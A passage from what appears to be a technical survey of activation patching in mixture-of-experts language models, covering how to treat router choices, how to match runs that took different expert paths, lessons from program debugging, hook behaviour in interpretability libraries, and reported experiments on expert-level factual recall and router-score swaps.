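The toy network runs one expert at a time and does not weight its output. In a real layer, an experimenter who holds the choice of experts must also decide whether to hold their weights. Suppose two experts return 10 and 0 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, for a sum of 7. A patch leaves their outputs unchanged but shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. Holding only the choice of experts gives 4, and holding the weights too gives 7. The difference of 3 counts towards the held effect if the weights are free to change, and towards the rerouting effect if they are held.

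Xu and colleagues, and Nguyen (2026) in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, hold the identities of the router's choices fixed and let the weights vary. This fits the idea of a choice as a discrete decision, and it keeps the smooth part of the router's response in the held effect. Du and colleagues copy the router scores, which copies both the identities and the weights at that layer.

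Removing an expert also requires a choice about the remaining experts' weights. If three experts have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is removed, the other two can keep their weights or be rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the remaining weights unchanged and does not let the router select a replacement. When *Routes of Reasoning* edits router scores to steer a model, the layer instead selects its experts again from the edited scores, and their weights again sum to one.

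The definition must also state how far the effects of a changed choice may spread. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes an experiment on routers that receive a stored state along with the usual token vector. The experiment weakens the stored state's influence on one router, recomputes only that router, and counts how often its top two experts change. This count measures how sensitive the router is to the stored state, but it cannot show whether a changed selection would have affected the output, because the new selection is not passed to later layers.

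When a model writes several tokens, the tokens it has already produced are a further set of choices. Nguyen distinguishes scoring the original answer again after a change, which holds those tokens fixed, from letting the model write a new answer, which recomputes them. An experimenter might well hold the tokens fixed while letting the routers select freely, so a report of the patch needs to cover both the tokens and the routing.

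### Shared random draws

Some networks choose partly at random, for example when they sample a word. A patched run and its comparison run can then share random draws or use new ones.

Suppose the toy router adds a random number to its sum, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The base input then uses A and returns 0 half the time, and uses B and returns 8 the other half. The outputs of two unpatched runs of the base input differ by 8 half the time if each run draws a new number, and never differ if both runs share the same draw.

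Patching h with recomputed choices and shared draws changes the output from 0 to 5 when the draw is 0, an effect of +5, and from 8 to 6 when the draw is 1, an effect of −2. With separate draws, the experimenter would see differences of 5, 6, −3 and −2 equally often. The average is 1.5 either way, but the experimenter needs shared draws to measure what the patch did in a particular run.

Pearl's definitions compare the same individual under the same background conditions, so they assume shared draws. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes a version in which the mediator is drawn at random from the distribution it has before the cause changes. For held choices, that would mean drawing a new expert from the base input's distribution instead of repeating the one from the base run. The two versions give the same average in the toy network, where the random number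 affects only the choice. Their averages can differ if the random number also affects the output in another way.

An experiment whose runs share a random draw still needs to be repeated with other draws. Lu and colleagues create their base runs by adding random noise to the subject's name in a factual prompt. They use one draw of noise per prompt and list the lack of repeated draws among their limitations.

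### States the model never reaches

One objection to holding choices is that it puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself. With h = 1.5 and u = 0, the toy router always selects B, so the held output of 3 comes from a combination the router would never produce. This matters more in a trained model, where a held effect could mostly reflect an expert's arbitrary response to a kind of token it never received in training.

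Recomputing the choices can cause the same problem. Suppose that h is exactly 1.5 times u in all natural inputs, including the base and source inputs. Then A normally receives values of h below 0.6, B receives values from 0.6 up to 1.2, and C receives values from 1.2 upwards. The patch sets h to 1.5 while u stays at 0, a combination that no natural input produces. Held choices send this value to A and recomputed choices send it to B, and it is outside the normal range of both. Only copied choices send it to an expert that normally receives such values, C, although the network as a whole is still in an unnatural state.

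So the objection favours recomputed choices less clearly than it first seems to. The two runs do still differ, because a recomputed run overrides only the mechanism of the patched site, whereas a held run also overrides every router that would have changed its selection. How much this matters probably depends on the case. Forcing a router to keep an expert that has slipped from eighth place to ninth is a small disturbance compared with forcing it to use one that it now ranks 200th. An experimenter can record these ranks during the patched run and report them with the effect.

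### When to use which definition

Recomputed choices are the right definition for predicting what an edit will do in use. When someone steers a deployed model by changing an activation, the edit affects the output both directly and through any changes in later routers' choices. A safety test that held those choices fixed could miss a harmful behaviour that appears only when the edit causes a router to select a different expert.

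Held choices suit questions about components that were already running. Lu and colleagues ask what one expert contributes to recalling a fact, given the experts the router selected, so they do not let another expert replace it. They acknowledge that the result does not show what would happen if the model were free to reroute.

Holding choices can also improve an analysis method. Nguyen tests Integrated Gradients, which divides an output score among the input tokens by adding up gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text. The shares should sum to the total change in the score. On the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B, using 200 steps, the sum was off by 47% for the median question when the routers selected experts again at every step. Replaying the selections from the real input reduced this error to 17%. However, the shares then describe a network whose routers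 cannot change their selections.

Copied choices help explain why a patch has less effect than expected. The site may not carry the relevant information, or it may carry information that the base run's experts cannot use. If the effect is small with held choices but large with copied ones, the second explanation becomes more likely. The experimenter should also copy the choices without patching the site, to check whether the source run's experts produce the effect by themselves.

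Unlike the other two definitions, copying choices requires every later choice in the base run to have a counterpart in the source run, so that there is a value to copy. Two prompts with the same number of tokens automatically meet this requirement in a model with the same routers at every layer, but two runs that stopped after different numbers of loops do not.

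## Matching the parts of two runs that took different paths

Every patch depends on matching a site in one run to a site in the other. In a dense transformer, the layer and token position are enough to identify the match. If the two runs took different paths, a site in one may have no counterpart in the other, or several possible ones.

### Sites that are missing from one run

If an expert ran only in the source run, the experimenter can force the base run's router to select that expert and then overwrite its output. But in a layer that runs eight experts per token, adding an expert means either dropping one of the base run's experts or running nine, which the layer never does by itself. If the experimenter drops one, the measured effect includes the loss of that expert's contribution.

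If the expert ran only in the base run, the other run has no value to copy, so the experimenter has to use either zero or the value the expert would have returned there. With zero, the patch tests whether the base run needs the expert.

A patch may also activate an expert that was inactive in both runs, as it does with expert B in the toy network. Researchers often test whether a component passes on a patch's effect by restoring the component to its base value and checking whether the effect disappears. They can't do this with expert B, which has no base value because it was inactive in the base run. They can only switch it off or replace it with another expert.

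One workaround for all three cases is to patch a larger site that every run has, such as the summed output of the whole mixture-of-experts layer. The patch is then well defined, but it no longer shows which expert mattered.

### Pairing loops and generated tokens

When a network loops, an iteration in one run often has several possible counterparts in the other. An experimenter can pair iterations by counting from the start, counting back from the end, or finding the most similar state.

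Suppose a looped network adds up a list, one number per loop, and its state is the running total. The base list is 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 1, 5, so the network takes seven loops, with totals 2, 3, 6, 8, 12, 13 and 18, and returns the last total. The source list is 5, 4, 6, 5, with totals 5, 9, 15 and 20. The experimenter wants to replace the total after the base run's fourth loop, which is 8, when the run still has to add 4, 1 and 5.

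| How the loops are paired | Source loop | Total copied | Output after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from the start | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| Counting from the end | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Most similar total | 2 | 9 | 19 |

Depending on the pairing, the patch changes the output by +12, −3 or +1. Counting from the start matches states after the same number of additions, while counting from the end matches states with the same number still to come. The experimenter could want either. Counting from the end is harder in networks with an exit rule, because the patch can change when the run stops, and the loop that was fourth from the end may then be sixth from the end.

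Pairing loops by similarity tends to make the patch look unimportant, because it selects the source value closest to the one it replaces. It would be better to pair loops by something other than the activation under study.

Generated text has the same problem. Suppose the base run outputs "The answer is 9" and the source run outputs "So the answer is 12". Counting words from the start pairs "9" with "is". Counting from the end correctly pairs "9" with "12", but would pair "9" with "apples" if the source output ended in "12 apples".

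Software debugging has dealt with this problem for longer, since programs also take different branches on different inputs. Sumner and Zhang's *Algorithms for Automatically Computing the Causal Paths of Failures* gives the example of a program whose loop runs twice. The variable z starts at 10. Each iteration subtracts 5 from z if x is greater than 3, then adds 4 to x. In the correct version, x starts at 2, so only the second iteration subtracts from z and the program prints 5. A bug makes x start at 6, so both iterations subtract from z and the program prints 0.

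Earlier debugging tools would pair the first subtraction in one run with the first subtraction in the other. This pairs the faulty run's first iteration with the correct run's second. There, x and z are the same in both runs, and the relevant difference is the loop counter, which is 0 in one run and 1 in the other. Copying the 1 into the faulty run ends its loop early, and it prints 5. The tool would therefore identify the harmless loop counter as the cause of the fault.

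Sumner and Zhang instead pair the runs by their structure, matching iterations first and then the statements within each iteration. The faulty run's first subtraction has no match, and the search for causes leads back to x's incorrect starting value. For a mixture-of-experts model, this suggests naming a site by its layer, token position, loop and expert. "The third time expert 17 ran" is a bad name because it depends on all the earlier routing.

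Sumner and Zhang (2010), in *Memory Indexing*, also give an example against pairing by similarity. A bug raises every value in a four-item linked list by one. An algorithm that minimizes differences pairs the second item of the correct list with the first item of the faulty one, the third with the second, and so on. It then reports that the list has lost its first item and gained a new last one, when in fact the list's shape is fine and all four values are wrong. They argue that the best match depends on what the program means, so in general no algorithm is guaranteed to find it. Their method identifies a piece of memory by where in the program's structure it was created. If the piece exists only in the failing run, they have to create it in the other run before copying anything into it, much as an experimenter has to select an idle expert before overwriting its output.

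### Delta debugging and confounded tests

Delta debugging, introduced by Zeller, is similar to activation patching. It compares a failing run of a program with a similar correct run. It replays the correct run up to some point, replaces part of the program's state with values from the failing run, and lets the program continue. If the failure now appears, the copied values were enough to cause it. The method then tries smaller sets of values until it can't shrink the set.

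In *Comparative Causality*, Sumner and Zhang (2013) use a seven-line program to show how this can go wrong. The program reads three numbers, x, y and z. If y is greater than 1 and z is less than 6, it sets y to 5. Otherwise it adds 1 to y. Then it prints y.

- The correct run reads 1, 1 and 3. The condition is false because y is not greater than 1, so the program adds 1 to y and prints 2.
- The "buggy" run reads 0, 2 and 6. The condition is false because z is not less than 6, so the program adds 1 to y and prints 3. (There is no real bug here, only a difference to explain.)
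- Copying y = 2 into the correct run, just before the condition, gives y = 2 and z = 3. The condition is now true, so the program sets y to 5 and prints 5.
- Copying both y = 2 and z = 6 makes the condition false again, and the program prints 3.

Delta debugging identifies y and z together as the cause of the 3. But z affects only the condition, which was false in both original runs, so the difference in z did not contribute to the difference in their outputs. Copying z seems necessary only because copying y alone makes the program take a branch that neither original run took.

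Sumner and Zhang call such a test confounded, meaning that the patched run reaches an execution point that neither original run reached, or uses a data dependence that neither used. A data dependence exists when one step reads a value that another step wrote. In statistics, confounding usually refers to a different problem, in which a common cause affects two variables.

The second condition can hold without any new branch. For example, a program might store the list 0, 1, 2, 3, write 5 at position z, and print the item at position y, counting positions from 0. With y = 1 and z = 2 it prints 1, and with y = 2 and z = 3 it prints 2. Copying y = 2 into the first run makes it print 5, because it now reads the position it has just overwritten. Every line ran in both original runs, but in those runs the last line never read the value that the line before it wrote.

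Delta debugging can also miss causes that work by preventing code from running. In another of Sumner and Zhang's examples, a program sets x to 3 if x is greater than y, and then prints x. The correct run reaches this step with x = 5 and y = 3 and prints 3. The buggy run reaches it with x = 1 and y = 6 and prints 1. Copying x = 1 into the correct run makes it print 1, so x looks like the whole cause. But copying x = 5 into the buggy run makes it print 5, not 3, because 5 is not greater than 6. The value of y also matters because it helps determine whether the program skips setting x to 3.

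Both problems were common. Sumner and Zhang applied delta debugging to 15 real bugs in the open-source programs find, gnuplot, grep, make and tar. Confounding by new branches affected 11 of the 15 bugs, and in 5 the method missed causes because code did not run. New data dependences also occurred, but they caused harm only by leading to new branches.

In one of the bugs, tar extracts a directory that already exists, with its backup option on. It wrongly treats this as an error and overwrites the files it has just extracted with their old versions. To find the cause, delta debugging takes a run in which tar created the directory successfully and copies in the return value that signals failure. Tar then checks the error code to see why it couldn't create the directory, but that code still comes from the successful run and does not indicate that the directory already exists. Tar therefore reports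 an unrecoverable error and stops, which happened in neither original run, and the search for the cause gets no further.

### Remedies from debugging

Sumner and Zhang's method compares states only at execution points that both runs reached and that match structurally. It tests every candidate cause in both directions. A set of values counts as sufficient only if copying it from the failing run into the correct run produces the failing result, and copying it the other way produces the correct result. In the example with x and y, this rules out x alone. The same reason for patching in both directions applies to Heimersheim and Nanda's case, in which two components must both be right.

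Dual slicing narrows the list of candidates. It starts from the difference in output and traces back through the steps that led to it in each run, keeping only those whose values differ between the runs or that occur in only one run. In the seven-line program, the trace reaches y but not z, because the condition that uses z had the same result in both runs.

The last part is an execution model that restricts the patched run to branches that at least one original run took. The ideal version also skips every step outside the dual slice, but Sumner and Zhang found it too slow and used an approximation:

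- If a condition had the same result in both original runs, the patched run must repeat that result.
- If the results differed, the patched run computes the condition normally.
- If only one original run reached the condition, the patched run repeats the result from that run.

In the seven-line program, the condition was false in both runs, so it stays false after the patch. Copying y = 2 now gives 3, as it should, and copying y = 1 in the other direction gives 2. In the tar example, only the failing run reached the error-code check, so the patched run repeats the result of that check and the search can continue.

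With these changes, the method found the root cause of 11 of the 15 bugs, compared with 4 for delta debugging. It took about 2.5 minutes per bug on average instead of 13.8, largely because dual slicing left fewer candidates to test. Its explanations averaged 35 program steps, compared with 330 for dual slicing alone. Sumner and Zhang judged the explanations by hand and checked them against the bug reports and fixes. For the other four bugs, the method correctly explained why the two runs differed, but the runs were too different for this to explain the bug.

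Choosing runs carefully can prevent many mismatches. In the earlier paper on causal paths, Sumner and Zhang avoid comparing runs on different inputs when they can. Instead, they rerun the failing input with one branch reversed and look for a reversal that produces the correct output. This worked for 80% of the failing cases in a standard test suite and for 8 of 12 real bugs. The equivalent in a mixture-of-experts model is to use the base input for the source run and change one router selection. All differences between the runs then come from that selection, but this method can't replace a comparison between prompts about two different landmarks.

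### A check for neural networks

We can apply the criterion to any patched run by checking whether it used an expert, a loop or an order that neither original run used.

For experts, the experimenter records which ones ran at each layer and token position in all three runs, and looks for any that appear only in the patched run. With held or copied choices there can't be any, because every later selection comes from one of the original runs. With recomputed choices there may be many. A patch at layer 10 of a 40-layer model that runs eight experts per token leaves about 240 later selections for each token, and one new expert among them is enough to make the test confounded under Sumner and Zhang's definition. The share of new selections and the weight the layers gave them are therefore more useful than a plain yes or no.

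Each expert can pass this check even when the combination is new. If the base run used experts 3 and 17 at some layer and the source run used 17 and 40, the patched run might use 3 and 40. The condition on data dependences would catch some cases like this, but it is too strict to apply literally. Each expert's output goes into the residual stream, which all later layers read. If a patch copies the source run's choice of experts, those experts read what the base run's experts wrote before the patch, so nearly every such patch would count as confounded.

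The data condition is more useful for loops. Suppose the base run takes seven loops and the source run takes four. A patched run of nine loops contains loops 8 and 9, which neither original run had. A patched run of five contains no new loop, but its output comes from the state after loop 5, which neither original run used as its final state. Something similar can happen in a masked diffusion model. If the base run fills three blanks in the order 1, 2, 3 and the source run fills them in the order 3, 2, 1, a patched run that starts with position 2 fills it while both neighbours are still blank. In each original run, one neighbour was already filled.

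Sumner and Zhang's execution model does not transfer directly to routers. A condition in a program has two possible results, so if the original runs differed, both results have already occurred. A router, however, can choose an expert that neither run used. One could adapt the model by restricting the router to experts that at least one of the two runs used at that layer and position. In the example with experts 3, 17 and 40, the patched run would use whichever two of these now score highest, even if expert 52 scores higher. This would be a compromise between held and recomputed choices.

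### Is a new path an error?

In the seven-line program, the patched run that printed 5 had y = 2 and z = 3 when it reached the condition. An ordinary run that reads 1, 2 and 3 has the same state at that point and also prints 5. So 5 is the right answer to what the program does when y becomes 2 and z stays at 3, and the 3 from the restricted run is wrong.

The 5 is a problem only for someone who wants to explain why two particular runs printed 2 and 3. Sumner and Zhang's method is for that purpose, which makes sense for a programmer with one failing run. Interpretability researchers usually want to learn about the model in general and use their two prompts as examples. If a patch brings in an expert that neither prompt used, the effect still shows how the model responds to the patched activation, but it would be wrong to report it as part of how the model processed either prompt.

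Two runs are too few to show whether the new path is typical of the model. The experimenter can record which experts the router selects over a large sample of ordinary text. If the new expert often handles similar tokens at that layer, the patched run probably shows normal behaviour that the two prompts happened not to trigger. If it almost never does, the result is more likely to be an artefact. The experimenter can also repeat the patch with other pairs of prompts. If the router picks the same new expert each time, it is probably responding to something in the patched activation, whereas a different expert each time looks more like noise.

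Passing the check does not make a run natural either, since a patch with held choices always passes the check on experts.

Discarding every patched run that fails the check removes the cases in which the patch changes routing most, so the average over the remaining runs will understate how much routing matters. Reporting the effect with and without those runs would avoid this.

### Hooks on modules that never run

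Experimenters rarely write patching code from scratch. Two widely used Python libraries, nnsight and TransformerLens, let them attach their own code to a named part of a network. The two libraries appear to behave differently if that part never runs.

In nnsight, the experimenter's code waits until the model reaches the module it refers to. The repository guide, written for version 0.5 and later, lists the error "Execution complete but ... was not provided" for code that is still waiting when the run ends. It gives one possible cause as the model never having called the module. A patch on an unselected expert should therefore raise this error if the expert is a separate module.

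The exception is text generation. If the experimenter's code loops over generation steps with no fixed end, it keeps waiting for another step after generation has finished. The library then gives only a warning and skips any code after the loop, which might include the line that saves the result.

The code must also refer to modules in the order the model runs them, a rule stressed in *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide for the related library nnterp. This is easy when the order is fixed. When the order depends on the input, the experimenter can read the router's selection first, then use an ordinary "if" statement, which nnsight allows, to refer to an expert only if the router selected it.

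TransformerLens places modules called hook points throughout a model. A hook point normally returns its input unchanged, but the experimenter can attach a function that replaces the value. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, these functions are ordinary forward hooks from PyTorch, the library both tools are built on. PyTorch runs a forward hook when the model calls the module. If the model never calls it, the function should never run, no error should appear, and the output should be the same as without the patch. The experimenter would then record an effect of zero, the same result as for a site that does not matter. A simple safeguard is to have the function count how often it runs.

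The count is also useful for looped models. A forward hook on a shared block runs at every loop, so a function meant to patch only loop 3 must track the loop number.

For mixture-of-experts models, TransformerLens has a component that wraps the whole layer and includes a hook for the router scores. The layer runs for every token, so a hook at that level can be matched between runs that used different experts, but it doesn't separate the experts.

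Small numerical errors can also make two runs take different paths. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that these errors can grow in mixture-of-experts models when they cause a router to select a different expert. It recommends using higher numerical precision or loading the weights without the library's usual preprocessing. An experimenter who checks whether a patch makes the router select new experts should first compare two unpatched runs of the same input under the settings planned for the experiment, because any differences between them can't be due to the patch.

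## Patching expert outputs and router scores in mixture-of-experts layers

A patch to a mixture-of-experts layer can replace the router's scores, the output of one expert, the combined output of all the selected experts, or the residual stream after the layer. These patches leave different parts of the base run in place, so their effects can differ widely even for the same pair of runs.

### Four sites in one layer

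Let x be the vector of the current token as it enters the layer. The router computes one score per expert, s = Wx + b, where W and b are learned. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write the rest of the layer as follows:

S = the k experts with the highest scores

g(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)), summing over all j in S

h = Σ g(i) · E(i, x), summing over all i in S

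Here E(i, x) is the output of expert i, and g(i) is its weight. The weights of the selected experts sum to 1. If the model has a shared expert, the layer adds that expert's output to h before adding the total to the residual stream.

The table gives an example with four experts and k = 2, using single numbers in place of vectors.

| Expert | Score | Output if it runs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.73 |
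| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | not selected |
| 4 | −1 | 5 | not selected |

The layer runs experts 1 and 2, and the weighted sum of their outputs is h = 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 0 = 7.3. If the residual stream was 50 before the layer and a shared expert returns 1, the stream is 50 + 7.3 + 1 = 58.3 afterwards.

| Site | What a patch replaces | What stays as in the base run |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores | Which experts run, and their weights | The vector the experts receive, and the shared expert |
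| One expert's contribution | That expert's weighted output | The selection and the other experts' outputs |
| Combined output h | Everything the selected experts add | The shared expert, attention and all earlier layers |
| Residual stream after the layer | Everything written so far at that position | Other positions |

Suppose an experimenter copies the router scores 0, 1, 2 and −1 from a source run. The layer now selects experts 3 and 2, and h becomes 0.73 × 20 + 0.27 × 0 = 14.6. In the source run, the same two experts received a different vector, so their outputs may have been quite different.

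Patching the residual stream replaces far more of the computation than patching the router, so Du and colleagues warn that a larger effect at the residual stream does not show that routing is unimportant. They consider it fairer to compare patching the router scores with patching the combined expert output, since both change only what the routed experts add.

### Tracing a fact to one expert

When patching a layer's combined output restores the model's recall of a fact, the next step is to find which expert was responsible. Lu and colleagues use prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where "Virginia" is the true answer and "Milan" is a false one. Their base run is the source run with noise added to the subject's name, and they measure the logit difference between the two answers.

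They first copy the output of a whole mixture-of-experts layer at the last token from the source run into the base run. The resulting rise in the logit difference is the layer's "rescue". They then take the most promising layer apart. An expert's contribution is the layer's output minus what the output would be without that expert, with the selection and the other weights held fixed. In the example above, expert 1 contributes 7.3. Expert 3 contributes zero because the router did not select it. To patch expert e, they add this difference to the layer's output in the base run:

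δ(e) = contribution of e in the source run − contribution of e in the base run.

If an expert ran only in the base run, its contribution in the source run is zero, so the patch removes whatever the expert added.

Lu and colleagues used 256 facts per model, half for choosing a layer and an expert and half for testing them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B they chose layer 44 of 48, so the patch can affect few later routers. The layer's mean rescue on the test facts was 0.90. Expert 69, one of the layer's 128 experts, had a mean rescue of 0.46, or 51.4% of the layer's.

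Several controls suggest that this expert carries information about the fact. Its rescue was on average 0.40 higher than that of other experts selected for the same prompt. It was 0.46 higher than that of the expert with the closest router weight, and still 0.19 higher after Lu and colleagues scaled both patches to the same size. Copying the expert's patch from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.03. They also repeated the choice of expert with 25 combinations of data split and selection threshold, and got expert 69 every time.

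The 51.4% is a share of what the layer restores, which is small. The noise lowered the logit difference by about 5.7 on average, so the layer restored about 16% of the loss and the expert about 8%. The patch did not make the true answer the model's top prediction for any test fact. The effect also varied by type of fact, with a mean rescue of 0.83 for citizenship and 0.02 for genre, though each figure rests on fewer than ten facts.

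Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of eight experts, gave a different result. The chosen layer, 19, had a mean rescue of 0.46. The best single-expert candidate, expert 6, had a rescue of only 0.10, less than the other experts selected for the same prompts. Patching both selected experts together gave 0.46, which is expected because together they make up the layer's output in the source run. The selected pair's rescue was 0.30 higher than that of random pairs, and 0.18 higher than that of other pairs drawn from the experts that ran in either the source or the base run.

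Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect in Mixtral comes from the selected pair of experts and not from one expert. But their comparison with other pairs is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Every alternative pair includes at least one expert that the source run did not use. That expert contributed nothing to the source run, so patching it can at best remove a harmful contribution from the base run. It is therefore not very surprising that patching the selected pair works better, since this restores two contributions from the source run.

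Selection frequency would have been misleading here. Mixtral's expert 6 ran for 83 of the 128 test facts, whereas picking two experts at random would include it for about 32, so someone looking only at the router would probably have called it a factual recall expert.

### Two measures for a swapped judgment

Router scores often contain information about the input. Du and colleagues tested whether copying the scores also transfers that information, using a task in which a model checks a step of a mathematical solution. They took 290 pairs of solutions from PRMBench, a benchmark with labelled reasoning errors. The two solutions in a pair are identical up to one step, which is correct in one and wrong in the other. The model reads the problem and the solution up to and including that step, then judges the step CORRECT or INCORRECT.

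They measured the judgment by a margin M, the log-probability of "INCORRECT" minus the log-probability of "CORRECT", each averaged over the word's tokens. A positive margin means the model leans towards "INCORRECT". They patched nine mixture-of-experts models at three sites: the router scores, the combined output of the routed experts, and the residual stream after the layer. When they patched the combined output in a model with a shared expert, they left the shared expert's output as it was in the base run.

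The first measure, T, comes from swapping activations within a pair. Write M(correct ← wrong) for the margin when the base run has the correct step and the source run has the wrong one. Then

T = ½ [M(correct ← wrong) − M(correct)] − ½ [M(wrong ← correct) − M(wrong)].

T is positive if, on average, the swaps move the judgment towards the label of the source step. A patch that merely disrupts the model can make T positive, so a positive T is not enough to show that the patch carried information about correctness.

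Suppose the unpatched margins are −2 for the correct step and +2 for the wrong one. Patch P lowers the model's confidence in general, halving both margins whatever the source. Patch Q transfers correctness, moving the margin by 1 towards the source's label if the source and target labels differ and leaving it unchanged if they agree.

| Patch | Base step | Unpatched margin | Margin with wrong source | Margin with correct source |
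|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (disrupts) | Correct | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| P (disrupts) | Wrong | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Q (transfers) | Correct | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Q (transfers) | Wrong | +2 | +2 | +1 |

For both patches, the correct step's margin rises by 1 when the source is wrong, and the wrong step's margin falls by 1 when the source is correct. So T = ½ × 1 − ½ × (−1) = 1 for both patches, although P does not depend on the source.

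The second measure, D, keeps the base run the same and changes only the source:

D = M(base ← wrong source) − M(base ← correct source),

averaged over correct and wrong base steps. For patch P, D is −1 − (−1) = 0 on the correct step and 1 − 1 = 0 on the wrong one. For patch Q it is 1 on both. The base run's own margin cancels out, as does any disruption that is the same for both sources. In the experiments, the two sources for D come from a pair about a different problem, matched where possible on the type and position of the error.

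D does not completely isolate correctness, because wrong steps also tend to be worded differently from correct ones. Du and colleagues checked this by comparing pairs of sources with the same label, one of which was worded more like a typical error. Wording explained little of the effect of residual-stream patches in six of the eight models they could check, but it seemed to account for about two-thirds of the effect in OLMoE-1B-7B.

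### Router scores reveal correctness but rarely transfer it

Du and colleagues first trained linear classifiers to predict whether a step was wrong from the model's router scores at the step's last token. In the eight models with recorded activations, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random wrong step above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the step's words reached about 0.74.

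Copying the router scores at every routed layer and every token of the step also shifted the judgment, with T positive in all nine models. The swap removed between about a third and two-thirds of the average gap between the margins of wrong and correct steps. Its effect was larger than that of random changes of the same size, though only barely in OLMoE.

The results for D were very different, as the table shows. "Clearly positive" means that the 95% confidence interval lies above zero.

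| Site | Where Du and colleagues patched | Models with a clearly positive D |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores | One layer, last token | 0 of 9 |
| Router scores | All routed layers, whole step | 1 of 9 |
| Combined output of routed experts | One layer, last token | 5 of 9 |
| Residual stream | One layer, last token | 8 of 9 |

The one exception for router scores was GPT-OSS-20B, where D was about 24% of T. In six other models, the upper end of the confidence interval for D was below 15% of T, so most of the effect of swapping router scores in those models does not depend on whether the source step was correct. GPT-OSS-120B had a larger T than the 20B model but a D close to zero, so the size of a patch's effect does not reliably indicate what the patch transfers.

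Patching one layer's router scores at the last token changed the selected experts in 35% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, so the low D was not due to patches that changed nothing. The test was also sensitive enough to detect correctness, since it did so at the residual stream in eight models.

Other results also suggest disruption. In eight of the nine models, scores copied from an unrelated problem had a larger T than scores from the paired solution, even though the paired solution should be the better source. (The unrelated scores also differed more from the base run's scores, which probably explains some of this.)

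A classifier can read correctness from router scores even though patching those scores does not transfer it, perhaps partly because much of the readable information does not affect the layer. Classifiers that used only the weights of the selected experts reached 0.69 to 0.79, about the same as classifiers that used only the words. The rest of the signal may lie in the scores of experts that the router did not select, which have little or no effect on the layer's output.

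Another reason is that a router patch copies the source run's choice of experts, but those experts still receive the base run's vector. In the toy network from the earlier sections, copying only the choice of expert had no effect at h = 0, yet the same choice mattered a lot at h = 1.5. A small D therefore suggests that the choice of experts rarely determines correctness by itself. The choice could still matter in combination with the source run's vector, but these experiments did not patch both.

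The results have some other limits:

- The positive results for the residual stream come from one layer and one token, whereas the strongest router test covers all routed layers and the whole step. Du and colleagues did not measure D for patches to the combined output at all layers.
- Gemma 4's D for router scores at all layers was 0.22, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.45. When they used total instead of average log-probabilities, the interval lay just above zero.
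- Averages can hide large individual effects. In a smaller test on naturally occurring errors, patching Gemma's router scores changed the margin by 0.001 on average in one direction of the swap, but the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, was 0.111.

### Forcing the router to select an expert

An experimenter can also raise the score of a chosen expert until the router selects it, instead of copying scores from another run. This tests how the expert can affect the output. The size of the edit matters because the scores also determine the weights on the selected experts' outputs. The table shows three such edits to expert 3 in the four-expert example.

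| Edit to expert 3's score | New score | Experts selected | Weight of expert 3 | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 and 2 | none | 7.3 |
| Soft: add half a standard deviation of the scores | 0.56 | 1 and 2 | none | 7.3 |
| Hard: raise to just above the highest score | 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 15.0 |
| Add 8 | 8 | 1 and 3 | 0.998 | 20.0 |

The soft edit changes nothing here because the expert still ranks below the top two. The hard edit gives the expert the same weight as the expert that previously ranked first. Adding 8 reduces the other selected expert's weight to almost zero.

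Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues used soft and hard edits to improve models' performance in languages other than English (*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, 2025). They had found that routing for other languages resembles routing for English most closely in the middle layers, and more closely for languages the model understands well. They therefore looked for experts that the router selects much more often for mathematical or medical text in English than for general text, and promoted those experts in the middle layers when the model answered questions in other languages.

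On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, average accuracy in languages other than English rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. The edits promoted only 22 experts in Qwen3, 12 in Phi-3.5-MoE and 9 in GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy on medical questions rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The changes in individual languages varied much more. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy in Swahili rose from 52.4% to 62.0%, while in Qwen3 accuracy in Thai fell from 84.8% to 80.4%.

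In this case, selection frequency identified useful experts. But Bandarkar and colleagues used the difference in frequency between two kinds of text, which is more informative than how often an expert runs overall. Even then, promoting experts worked only under narrow conditions, and switching them off never helped. For each model, they had to tune the strength of the edit and the threshold for choosing experts, and promoting experts slightly outside the middle layers lowered accuracy.

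Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced tokens along whole paths of experts. To build a path for a concept such as religion, they ran a few words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each layer, they recorded the top-scoring expert for each word and chose the most common one as the target. They then added a constant, usually 8, to the target's score at each of 16 middle layers while the model generated text. As a control, they did the same with one random expert per layer.

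The clearest effect was on format. The colon in a Python type annotation normally takes a different path from the colon in a clock time. When Athmaram and colleagues forced the annotation colon onto the clock-time path, this time over 32 layers, the model wrote strings of digits instead of a type. Digits made up 79% of the output, compared with 9% without the edit and 2% with a random path.

Forcing a concept's path had a subtler effect. The religion path was built from Chinese words and tested on English religion words, so it could not raise their probability by repeating the tokens it was built from. Their probability was 7.1 times as high as with a random path, but still below 1%. The money path also raised the probability of money words, but the model wrote no more of them than with a random path.

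They suspect that the format persists because one digit makes the next more likely. When they forced the path for only the first four tokens, digits still made up 60% of the output. If they are right, generated text can exaggerate the effect of an expert path, because the tokens the model has already generated also influence later ones.

### Is it the expert or its weight?

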